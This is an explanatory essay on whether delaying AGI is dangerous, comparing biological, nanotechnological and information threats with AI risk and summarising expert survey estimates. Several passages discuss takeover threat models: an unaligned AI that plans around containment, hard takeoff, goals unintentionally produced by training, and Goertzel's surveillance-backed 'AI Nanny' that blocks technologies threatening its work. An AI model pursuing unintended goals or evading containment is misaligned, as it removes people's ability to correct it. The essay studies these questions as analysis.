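# The risks of delaying beneficial AGI: biological, nanotechnological and information threats

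## What it means to say that delaying AGI is dangerous

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Many people who worry about AGI want its developers to slow down. Other writers, including the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, reply that slowing down is also dangerous, because catastrophes that AGI could prevent might happen before it is built. They have in mind engineered diseases, weapons made with advanced nanotechnology, and attacks on the computer systems and shared knowledge that societies depend on. Goertzel thinks an early AGI could protect humanity from its own inventions.

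The claim that delaying AGI is dangerous is narrower than the claim that AGI would be useful. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that AGI could do no harm if nobody ever built it, but that humanity would then miss out on massive benefits, such as higher living standards and deeper knowledge. Missing out on those would be a loss, perhaps an enormous one, but staying poorer for longer does not in itself make the world more dangerous. Showing that delay is dangerous requires identifying a disaster, explaining how AGI would have stopped it, and giving some reason to think that nothing else would have stopped it in time.

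### AGI, alignment and the word "beneficial"

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in how much capability they require. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) defines AGI as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) sets a higher standard for superintelligence, defining it as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. A chess computer does not qualify because it is good at only one thing. Neither does the scientific community, because it is not integrated enough to count as a single intellect; nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it.

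Writers on delay often conflate human-level AGI with superintelligence. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reasoned that an aligned superintelligence could eliminate all further risks, since by definition it would be powerful enough to do so. This reasoning does not apply to an AGI that merely matches people. An AGI as capable as a good epidemiologist would help in a pandemic, but it would not put an end to pandemics.

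As of December 2026, AI models can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Full AGI still does not exist, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) treats it as something nobody can yet launch.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and limits that its designers and users intend. The philosopher Toby Ord told Andy Fitch in an interview about his book *The Precipice* that the people working directly on this problem have found it much harder than one might have thought, and that some of them are among the leading voices of concern. Alignment does not guarantee a good result for everyone, because an AGI might do exactly what a small group of owners want at the expense of everybody else. Bostrom listed this risk in 2003.

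A beneficial AGI is one that acts for human good. Delaying AGI is dangerous only to the extent that the AGI would have been beneficial, since postponing one that would have killed everyone would not make anyone less safe. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether the AGI would be beneficial.

### The three threats

In this debate, a biological threat is usually an engineered disease agent that might escape from a laboratory or reach the public in a deliberate attack. Biological weapons have so far been hard to spread. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name, points out that biological toxins tend to dissipate in wind, rain and sun, and asks whether synthetic biology (the design and construction of organisms) will remove that obstacle. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that defence in biology is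 inherently harder than attack, and that in the extreme case one capable zealot could make superintelligence irrelevant by wiping out humanity before it arrives. The paper does not estimate how likely this is.

The nanotechnological threat comes from molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products atom by atom with programmable nanoscale machines. Nobody has built such a system. The fear is that people would use the technology for war or terrorism, or that self-copying devices would consume the living world, a scenario known as "gray goo". Goertzel expects more warning of this threat than of a biological one, because a molecular assembler would need hardware advances that outsiders would probably notice. Laboratories are already openly building up the equipment for synthetic biology, and he thinks an obscure laboratory might produce a robust new pathogen with little warning.

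Authors differ on what the third threat is. In a 2010 essay, Goertzel listed nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI, meaning AI that is good at a limited range of tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry about cyberattacks, specifically the spread of "capable AI hackers". Bostrom mentions AI that destabilises people's "individual or collective epistemic systems", their means of finding out what is true, which is closer to mass deception. The label "information threats" covers all of these, along with broken encryption, but they need different remedies, since patching software does not counter propaganda.

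AI also adds to the other dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI virologists and AI hackers as tools that would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* argues that breakthroughs on the way to superintelligence could raise the biological risk so much that superintelligence itself would add less to it. Some of the danger that AGI is supposed to remove therefore comes from the research that leads to AGI.

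### Which disasters count

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts such catastrophes into four classes:

- extinction;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches the technological powers it could have had;
- flawed realisation, in which it reaches them in some dismal and irreparable form;
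- subsequent ruination, in which it reaches them in good shape and then loses everything.

Ord gave Fitch two examples that are easier to picture. In one, a collapse leaves the survivors as foragers forever in a ruined environment. In the other, a totalitarian regime controls the whole world and cannot be overthrown. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's research group at Oxford, suggested that it is sometimes better to speak of extinction risk, because everyone understands the phrase. But the phrase leaves out both of Ord's cases, since people are still alive in them.

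Most disasters are far less severe than an existential catastrophe. Even a pandemic that killed a hundred million people, which would be among the worst events in history, would not by itself be existential. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a larger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit disagreed with them because only the war with no survivors destroys the whole future. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive has much less reason to agree with him.

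Sources on this subject often mix estimates of mass-casualty disasters with estimates of extinction. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance of a pandemic that kills tens of millions, and another gives a 5% chance that AI causes extinction. Although the probabilities are the same, comparing the two risks requires deciding how much worse extinction is. Lesser disasters also matter because they can make an existential catastrophe more likely. Ord guessed that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the coming century's existential risk, even though such a war might leave many survivors.

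Bostrom counts the ability to create superintelligent minds among the powers of a technologically mature civilisation, and he mentions a stable global regime that blocks further technology as one way for humanity to get stuck. Under his classification, a ban on AGI that nobody could ever lift might itself be an existential catastrophe, of the stagnation kind, but a ten-year pause would fall far short of one.

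### Risks that build up and risks taken once

A state risk accumulates for as long as a vulnerable condition lasts. A family living on a flood plain, for example, faces a small chance of a flood every year, so the longer they stay, the more likely they are to experience at least one. People incur a transition risk once, in passing from one condition to another. When someone crosses a busy road, the danger depends on the traffic and on how carefully they look, not on how long they waited on the kerb. Bostrom, who seems to have originated the distinction, calls transition risk "step risk".

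Time spent under a state risk always adds to the danger. According to the reference entry *State vs. step risk*, there is no presumption for or against postponing a transition risk. The case for postponing depends on whether waiting makes the transition safer.

Launching the first AGI is the usual example of a transition risk. Bostrom illustrates both kinds of risk with the example of a patient who has severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient runs a small risk of death each day, which accumulates over time. Surgery carries a much larger risk all at once, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years of life. The patient might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but not indefinitely.

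The disease in this analogy stands for the background hazard, the yearly probability of catastrophe from all causes other than the launch of AGI. A single yearly figure is convenient, but not every risk is constant. Asteroids arrive at a steady rate, while molecular weapons pose no danger until someone can build them, and then they might pose a great deal. For this reason McAleese classes nanotechnology and synthetic biology as sources of step risk, like AI. The background hazard may stay nearly flat for years and then jump, and how dangerous a delay is depends on whether the jump happens during it. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that the order of arrival matters, because superintelligence may deal with nanotechnology if it comes first, but humanity has to survive both if nanotechnology comes first. McAleese objects that hurrying AGI so that it arrives first leaves less time for alignment research,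 which could cancel the gain.

By 2014 Bostrom judged the risk of remaining in the present condition to be low compared with the risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on his book, records an unusual objection from Kenzi Amodei. There are roughly 10²² detectable stars and no sign of any civilisation spreading among them, so some step between a lifeless star system and a spreading civilisation must be extremely hard to pass. If that step is still ahead of humanity, runaway AI is unlikely to be the obstacle, because the AI would presumably spread visibly too. The danger would then be something else, probably something that comes before AI. This gives some reason, though not a strong one, to take the risk of remaining in the present condition more seriously. The argument relies on a disputed way of reasoning from one's own existence, and the hard step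 may well be in the past. A member of the group also replied that an AI could destroy its makers and then not spread.

### The comparison

Delaying AGI by a year leaves humanity exposed to hazards that AGI would have removed during that year, but it also gives safety researchers another year to reduce the risk from AI itself. The delay makes humanity less safe overall only if it adds more risk than the safety work removes.

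Suppose, using invented numbers, that launching AGI today carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and that a year of safety work would lower it to 9.5%. Suppose also that the background hazard is 0.2% a year and that a successful AGI would remove half of it. Waiting a year then cuts the launch risk by 0.5 percentage points but adds about 0.09 points of background risk that AGI could have prevented. The figure is slightly below 0.1 because an AGI whose launch goes wrong protects nobody. Waiting is safer in this case. If the background hazard were 2% a year, waiting would add about 0.9 points, and launching now would be safer. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, notes that the same trade-off arises elsewhere, for instance with a geoengineering project that might end the danger from climate change or might cause a catastrophe of its own.

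McAleese guessed at numbers for this comparison. He supposed that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. He put the yearly state risk from asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and similar threats at 0.003%. On those figures, a year of delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

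Dangerous new technologies are a harder case. McAleese added up published estimates of their risk and got about 8% over the century, close to the 10% he took for AI. He left the answer open, though he thought one more year of delay might still help. His own test supports that delay more strongly than he does, because it compares risks over a single year, and 8% spread evenly over a century is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Against this, he guessed that a year of safety work would lower the risk from AI by one percentage point. To reverse the result, the new dangers would have to be concentrated in the near future, or safety work would have to achieve far less than he guessed. Either could be true. He calls the one-point figure very uncertain, and the result depends almost entirely on it.

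Anyone who wants to do better has to estimate four quantities:

1. **The size of the threats.** How likely is each catastrophe in a given year without AGI, and would it be existential or something less?
2. **The share that AGI would remove.** If vaccines, inspections or ordinary software could do the same job, a year without AGI costs less than the size of the threat suggests.
3. **The rate of safety progress.** McAleese expects returns to diminish as researchers solve the easier problems. Pulling the other way, the field is growing, and its experiments become more relevant as the systems they use come to resemble the first AGI.
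4. **Whether a delay would hold.** If one company stops and its rivals carry on, the world gets its AGI at about the same time from somebody else. Computer hardware also gets cheaper during a pause, so that more groups could afford to build AGI at the end of it.

### Three kinds of delay

"Delay" can refer to quite different policies, and the comparison comes out differently for each.

The simplest kind of delay stops work on AGI alone while work on everything else continues. Humanity then faces the full background hazard throughout the delay. Goertzel doubts that such a delay has much value, because each technology has defensive uses as well as dangers, and AGI's defensive uses would be unavailable.

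Another policy is to delay all the dangerous technologies together, roughly as the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in his 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". If it worked, it would remove much of the harm of delaying AGI, because engineered pathogens and molecular weapons would be delayed too. Goertzel thinks that stopping everything would require a global police state and would probably fail even then. A more selective policy, differential technological development, slows dangerous technologies and speeds up protective ones. McAleese favours it but admits that the coordination may be hard to achieve. A pause on advanced AI in general would hold back some of the background hazard without any control over biology or nanotechnology, because AI short of AGI makes cyberattacks and perhaps biological attacks easier. The pause would have to cover more than the last step to AGI to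 have this effect.

The remaining option is to build AGI and then delay its release. Bostrom expects a month of deliberate pause once AGI is ready to deploy to improve safety more than a month of delay before that point. Until AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and hope that what they learn still applies. Afterwards they can test AGI itself and use it to help with the work. He expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks and months of the pause. He wants the pause to be short, partly because the danger may already be rising by then, as systems close to AGI could have spread the ability to make new bioweapons or run swarms of armed drones. This position, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", puts him against a long moratorium on AGI research and in favour of holding back the finished system for a while.

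## The argument for speed and the argument for caution

Goertzel argued against holding back AGI in a 2010 essay, available on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), and returned to the argument in his 2015 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The essay responds to what he called the "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably cause human extinction. He had encountered this idea among people around the Singularity Institute, a research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

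Neither text numbers its premises. Put together, they come to roughly this:

1. As technology advances, fewer people with less specialised knowledge can do more damage to more people.
2. Nobody can simply assume that defences will keep ahead of attacks.
3. AGI could help people defend themselves.
4. Stopping all the dangerous technologies would take a global police state, and even that would probably fail.
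5. Stopping AGI alone would take away a defence while the other dangers kept growing.
6. AGI is not very likely to kill everyone, and it is quite likely to save people from terrorists armed with other advanced technologies.

Goertzel concludes that people should go on building AGI, carefully and openly, and learn about its dangers by experimenting with early versions.

The argument depends mostly on the judgement about the odds. Someone could accept everything else on the list and still want a delay because they think AGI would probably kill everyone. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) illustrates how much the two camps agree on. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, opened the exchange by listing points on which he and Goertzel seemed to agree, including that powerful technologies can destroy humanity, that people are unlikely to halt technological progress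 voluntarily, and that AGI could be either an existential catastrophe or the best thing that ever happens.

The claims about damage, defence and policing are empirical, even if some of them concern machines and governments that do not exist yet. If AGI would be a defence, then stopping it removes one. By contrast, Goertzel calls his own estimates of the odds subjective and says that such estimates are tricky to debate when the situation is radically new. He complains that Bostrom gives no particularly strong arguments for the opposite estimates, but Goertzel gives none for his own either.

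### Fewer people, more damage

Goertzel supports the claim about growing destructive power mostly with examples. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) asks the reader to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists, first in 2011 and then a couple of decades later. In 2015 he added that intelligence agencies collect far more video and audio than they can review. AI has since become much better at analyzing such recordings in bulk, so this bottleneck has probably eased.

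John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, expressed the same claim mathematically in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*. Suppose that *N* people can each end civilisation, that they act independently, and that each has the same probability *P* of doing it in any given year. The chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is (1 − *P*) raised to the power *Ny*. For small *P*, the median survival time is about 0.69 divided by *NP*. If molecular biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the median survival time is 231 years with 3,000 of them and 23 years with 30,000.

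In the model, software that makes ten times as many people capable of building a plague raises the risk as much as making each capable person ten times as likely to try. About 180,000 people published five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Sotos uses this figure as a rough proxy for the number of people with sophisticated knowledge. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing a plague, the median time until one did so would fall to 3.8 years.

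That last figure casts doubt on the inputs, because if it had been right since the end of 2015, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of lasting until the end of 2026. (Survival is weaker evidence than it looks, since people can only ever observe that they have survived.) Probably either far fewer than 180,000 people could do it, or the chance that each of them would is much lower than one in a million. Sotos chose that probability for illustration, though he thinks it is too low for people who really have the ability. The model shows how risk grows with the number of capable people, but it does not estimate that number.

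He also gives reasons why he expects defence in biology to lag behind attack. Microbes can spread widely before anyone has developed and distributed a countermeasure. Repairing a living body is harder than damaging it, and treatments, unlike weapons, have to be safe. Defenders have to prepare for every target an attacker might choose. Medical researchers are also learning how to get past the immune system, because it destroys the viruses that carry gene therapies.

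These reasons support Goertzel's doubts about defence, but they also raise a problem for his claim that AGI would help. Sotos points out that even a hostile superintelligence might have to wait for physical things, such as seven billion doses of a vaccine-resistant virus. The same must be true of a friendly one. An AGI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to manufacture and administer it. How much AGI speeds up defence therefore depends on which steps are slowest, and those may be production and delivery rather than design.

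Sotos rejects the idea of rescue by a benevolent superintelligence as "the pinnacle of hubris", which is more a jibe than an argument. He argues more persuasively that a superintelligence has to excel in every field, so software that excels at biology has to exist first. People who hurry towards superintelligence for protection against engineered plagues would then get the plague-designing software before the protection. Strictly speaking, the two could arrive together, but a gap seems likely, and humanity would be especially exposed during it.

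Sotos concludes that money and attention should go first to offensive biotechnology and only then, if at all, to superintelligence. In one calculation, adding a superintelligence to the 3,000 biologists shortens civilisation's median survival by just 28 days, but this assumes that the superintelligence is no more dangerous than one additional biologist. Sotos also considers a murderous superintelligence with a 5% chance per year of ending civilisation, which makes it equivalent to 50,000 biologists. Adding it to the 3,000 biologists cuts the median from 231 years to about 13. Adding it to 180,000 cuts the median only from 3.8 years to about 3, because the biologists already account for most of the risk. So superintelligence is unimportant only if an enormous number of people can already end civilisation, which nobody has shown.

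### Giving the technologies up

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, started from much the same fear as Goertzel and drew the opposite conclusion. His 2000 essay concerns genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which for him included intelligent machines. Joy feared that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse these technologies, whereas building a nuclear weapon also takes rare materials and large plants. He also feared that their products could copy themselves, so that a single release might keep growing. He proposed relinquishment, which means giving up the most dangerous lines of research and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a sign that this was possible.

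One of Goertzel's two replies to Joy is that humanity has never known what it was doing, and has plunged into unknown territory ever since people stopped living as hunter-gatherers. This reply is weak because a risk that could ruin one valley is different from one that could kill everybody, and humanity can look back on its past risks only because it happened to survive them.

Goertzel's practical reply is stronger. Many governments and companies develop these technologies for their own reasons, and readers of Joy's essay could not stop them. If the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, Goertzel wrote in 2011, China and Russia would most likely see a fantastic opportunity. He also expects AGI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it promises enormous commercial benefits. Controlling nuclear weapons already strains international politics, although they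 require special materials and have little commercial use.

This shows that a halt by one country would achieve little. Joy, however, wanted a general agreement with verification, and whether governments could reach one is an empirical question about politics. The talk of a police state also leaves out the options between stopping everything and stopping nothing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained relinquishment", which means giving up particular dangerous applications while continuing the rest of the field. Goertzel doubts that regulators could keep up, and expects selective rules to become harder to enforce as destruction becomes cheaper. He may be right about regulators, but his doubt applies most to technologies that need little equipment, and some dangerous technologies may need more.

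Goertzel does not favour rushing ahead regardless of the risks. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) reject the idea that the only choices are throttling AGI and proceeding recklessly. The programme at the end of his IEET essay allows for a pause. Researchers would first build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers or robot butlers, and study their ethics along with their intelligence. Humanity would then decide what to do next with much better knowledge, and one option he lists is to stop because the risks are too great. This is in tension with his insistence, a few paragraphs later, that the human race will not voluntarily halt technological progress.

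### A temporary guardian

Another option on Goertzel's list is an "AI Nanny", which would watch over humanity and prevent AGI and other technologies from going wrong. He worked out the proposal in 2011 and developed it in a paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The Singularity is the hypothetical point at which self-improving AI transforms the world in ways no one can predict.

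In the 2011 version, the AI Nanny is an AGI somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above them as they are above apes. It has access to worldwide surveillance systems and controls a great many robots. Its goals include:

- ending disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods;
- preventing the development of technologies that would stop it from doing its job;
- avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
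- leaving its own goals alone and not rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The 200 years, a number Goertzel picked for convenience, would give people time to work out how to create a superintelligence that acts for human good. He argues that a nanny of this kind would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably brings about a good future, and that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. He calls the last point a value judgement and the rest empirical claims, none of them certain.

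The best-known opponent of delaying AGI wants to delay superintelligence for up to two centuries. He disagrees with the cautious side largely about how to do it, because he would rely on a machine to hold superintelligence back and they would rely on governments.

The reference entry *Nanny AI* records that Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon suggested that programming a safe AI nanny requires solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly superintelligence. A stronger version of this objection holds that the nanny would be the harder of the two, which Goertzel finds wholly implausible. He says that keeping a system's goals fixed while it repeatedly rewrites itself is a deep problem, and that the nanny would avoid it by hardly rewriting itself. That seems right, but somebody would still have to give the nanny the right goals, and he admits to having no perfect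 solution. As a safeguard, he would make it open-minded about having misunderstood its instructions, but he concedes that it could misunderstand that instruction too. Its inhibition against changing its goals would then make the mistake harder to correct.

Goertzel also thought the difficulty of controlling an AGI depends on how people build it. He saw little problem with an AGI that has explicitly written goals, like his own OpenCog project, and a more serious one with an AGI whose designers only weakly understood how it worked inside. He expected that people would develop the explicit-goal kind first. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, which learn from data and have no written list of goals for an engineer to edit, so they look much more like the kind he worried about.

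In *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, a reader called the total surveillance state the elephant in the room, since someone would have to watch everything to stop people from misusing dangerous technologies. Goertzel accepts that his nanny would be a kind of police state and hopes that compassion and material abundance would make it very different from past ones. Perhaps they would, but he had dismissed Joy's proposal partly because a global police state is ethically questionable, and that objection also applies to a more competent one.

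Installing it would require either far more cooperation between powerful governments than exists today, or one party imposing it on everyone else. Goertzel acknowledges both possibilities and expects cooperation to become easier as the dangers become more obvious. If he is right, a treaty to pause AGI would also become easier, because governments that could agree to hand the world's surveillance systems and robots to a machine could surely agree to limit what their laboratories build.

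### AGI as the larger danger

Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008) is an early statement of the case for caution. He warns against imagining AI as a kind of person. Human minds occupy a tiny part of the vast space of possible minds, and a powerful AI outside that part could be lethal without hating anyone, because it would have other uses for the matter that people and their surroundings are made of.

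Goertzel could not find a clear written argument for the Scary Idea, so in 2010 he constructed one himself from four claims. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI whose values were only roughly human might soon lose all respect for them. An AGI that reached a certain level would quite likely improve itself very fast, in a "hard takeoff" that nobody could stop. Unless this process began with a provably friendly design, it would very probably produce something that did not respect people's right to exist.

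He finds the claim about random minds fairly plausible but irrelevant, because people will design and teach the AGIs that get built. He thinks human values are robust, since they have changed a great deal over history and already take many forms. He considers a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent person, which would give some warning. He wrote in 2010 that he had no strong sense of the probability of a good outcome after a takeoff.

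Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pressed the case again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book answers the point about design and teaching by arguing that developers grow a modern AI rather than write its goals. They adjust billions of numbers until it performs well in training, but good performance does not reveal what the system will pursue once it has more power and options. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food, only for people to invent sweeteners with hardly any energy. They expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, and they want an international agreement to stop anyone from building one.

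The comparison with evolution is good evidence that training can produce goals nobody intended, but weaker evidence that those goals would almost certainly lead to extinction. Goertzel made a similar complaint about Bostrom in 2015, saying that he keeps moving from "possible" to "quite likely" without much justification. But the complaint applies to Goertzel as well, because he can't know that the odds of disaster are "not that high" if nobody knows how an AGI's goals will turn out.

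The case for caution holds even if AGI is far from certain to be unaligned. An unaligned AGI would add a threat without removing any, because a machine that disregards human welfare has no reason to protect people from plagues. Unlike a virus or the other threats, it could also plan ways around attempts to contain it. If the chance of creating such a machine is even one in ten, AGI may well be the largest single danger of the century. The *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as calling superintelligent AI "the number one risk for this century".

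Solving alignment would not settle the matter either. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is that superintelligence would confer great power and make dangerous technologies easier to build, whether or not a machine escapes control. He adds that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists new bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the challenges that rapid AI progress would bring.

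Goertzel partly agrees. In 2010 he was much more worried about nasty people using early AGIs for massive destruction than about hard takeoffs. This reasonable worry weakens his case for speed. It is easy to believe that AGI could help defenders, but to show that delay is dangerous, he needs it to help them more than it helps attackers.

### Which should come first

Bostrom's 2003 argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology seems at first to avoid this dispute, because it appears to favour speed even if AI is the most dangerous technology. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence carries a 30% risk of existential catastrophe, that advanced nanotechnology carries a 10% risk, and that a superintelligence that turns out well removes the danger from nanotechnology. The total risk is 30% if superintelligence comes first, but 37% if nanotechnology comes first, because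 humanity then has to survive both. Bostrom concluded that superintelligence should come as soon as possible, though "with great care".

The calculation assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Bostrom pointed out this assumption when he repeated the argument in his 2014 book. With these numbers, waiting is better if the extra years allow researchers to cut the risk from superintelligence below about 22%. If they cut it to 20%, for example, the total risk with nanotechnology first is 28%. By then Bostrom thought that earlier arrival was probably bad on balance. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he reasoned that faster progress in computer hardware would let people build machine intelligence by brute force with less understanding of how it works, and would give small projects, which are less likely to care about safety, a better chance of building it first.

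Another assumption is that superintelligence will come sooner or later whatever anyone does. Bostrom said so in 2003. If people could choose never to build it, they would face a 10% risk from nanotechnology in the example, compared with 30% from building superintelligence first. But they would have to give up everything else superintelligence might offer and maintain a ban that never fails.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter also considers which technology should come first, and on this question he is closer to Goertzel than one might expect. He greatly preferred friendly AI to arrive before nanotechnology, because friendly AI would help with nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not help make AI friendly. Nanotechnology might even make things worse by supplying huge computers that let people build AI without understanding it. But this preference supports the case for speed only if hurrying brings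 friendly AI sooner, and hurrying can bring AI sooner without making it friendly.

### Precaution and its rival

Nobody has reliable probabilities, and the precautionary principle is the best-known rule for deciding without them. Its strong form restricts an activity that might plausibly cause serious harm until there is good evidence that the activity is safe. Under a milder version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

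The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids launching AGI, because extinction is a plausible result and nobody has good evidence that it will not happen. It also forbids delaying AGI, because a plague could plausibly kill millions whom an AGI would have saved, and nobody has good evidence that delay is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued more generally that because every option carries risks, a rule against taking any serious risk forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. In practice, people escape this paralysis by applying the principle to one option and overlooking the other, as when they call AGI an experiment on humanity or call a pause a death sentence.

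One might reply that the harms are unequal, because AGI could kill everyone while most plagues could not. That is a good reply, but it depends on comparing the sizes and likelihoods of two harms, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in the 2000s as an alternative. Under this principle, people weigh the harms of a restriction, including the opportunities it destroys, alongside the risks of the innovation, and whoever wants the restriction bears the burden of proof. Goertzel's attitude is close to this. Supporters of a pause would have to prove that it would do more good than harm, which nobody can do. But an AGI could be a restriction too. One that killed everyone would end all human innovation, and the AI Nanny would forbid, for as long as 200 years, any technology that threatened its work. The builders of such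 machines would therefore also have to prove their case, which they cannot do.

More's principle is mostly an instruction to weigh costs and benefits. It forbids both options only if someone insists on proof that the benefits outweigh the costs before acting. Without that demand, applying the principle means estimating the costs and benefits of each option.

An essay on the IEET site goes further, treating existential risk as an unprecedented opportunity to extend human abilities. It compares preparing for the worst to a vaccine, which turns a potential liability into a benefit. But a vaccine works because the patient survives it. People may well come out of a limited disaster better prepared for the next one, whereas extinction would leave no one to learn from it. Whether the comparison holds for a given threat depends on how likely that threat is to kill everyone, and neither principle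 provides a way to estimate that probability.

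## Expert estimates of how likely each catastrophe is

Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can calculate the probability of extinction from past cases. The available figures are people's judgements. Most of the best-known ones are now partly out of date, because the people who gave them had not seen AI systems like those of 2026.

### Early estimates

In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford filled in an informal survey. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. The median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5% from weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 5% from superintelligent AI, 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.5% from a nanotechnology accident. The median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

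The order changes for smaller disasters. For at least a million deaths, the medians were 30% for an engineered pandemic, 25% for nanotechnology weapons and 10% for AI. The median for AI was 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction, so respondents apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. For engineered pandemics, the median fell from 10% for a billion deaths to 2% for extinction, which suggests that they expected most such plagues to leave survivors.

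Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously. They do not say how many people answered, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Even so, there are few other estimates of the risk from nanotechnology, since the later exercises described here do not estimate it separately.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord published his personal estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe, not only extinction, over the next hundred years. He gave 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks, and 1 in 50 for other human-made risks. He gave nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each, and put the total risk at about 1 in 6. The 1 in 50 covers nanotechnology along with dystopias, aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments, so his estimate for nanotechnology alone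 must be lower.

Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found that range surprisingly narrow for such a topic. He also could not tell whether Ord's "unaligned AI" category includes the risk from people misusing an AI that obeys them.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of his estimates had changed much, and he gave no new ones. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. On pandemics, scientists had developed COVID-19 vaccines in record time, but chatbots might help amateurs make pathogens. On AI, he was somewhat reassured that language models are not inherently agents, meaning systems that act in the world to achieve goals. This is less reassuring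 now that developers have turned them into agents, as he expected they could.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts and 89 were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-run questions, mostly about politics and economics. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, wrote down their reasons, and tried to persuade one another. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for correctly guessing what the others would predict.

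The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, against 0.38% for superforecasters, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. Williams reports a hundredfold gap for engineered pathogens, 1% against 0.01%, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The organisers kept the pathogen questions out of the team discussions because they feared that participants might come up with ideas useful to attackers. Only seven biology experts answered the final version of these questions.

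Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that months of argument did not materially change either side's views, even though participants had a financial incentive to persuade each other. The two groups are therefore unlikely to have disagreed only because they had not heard each other's arguments.

### From a century to a year

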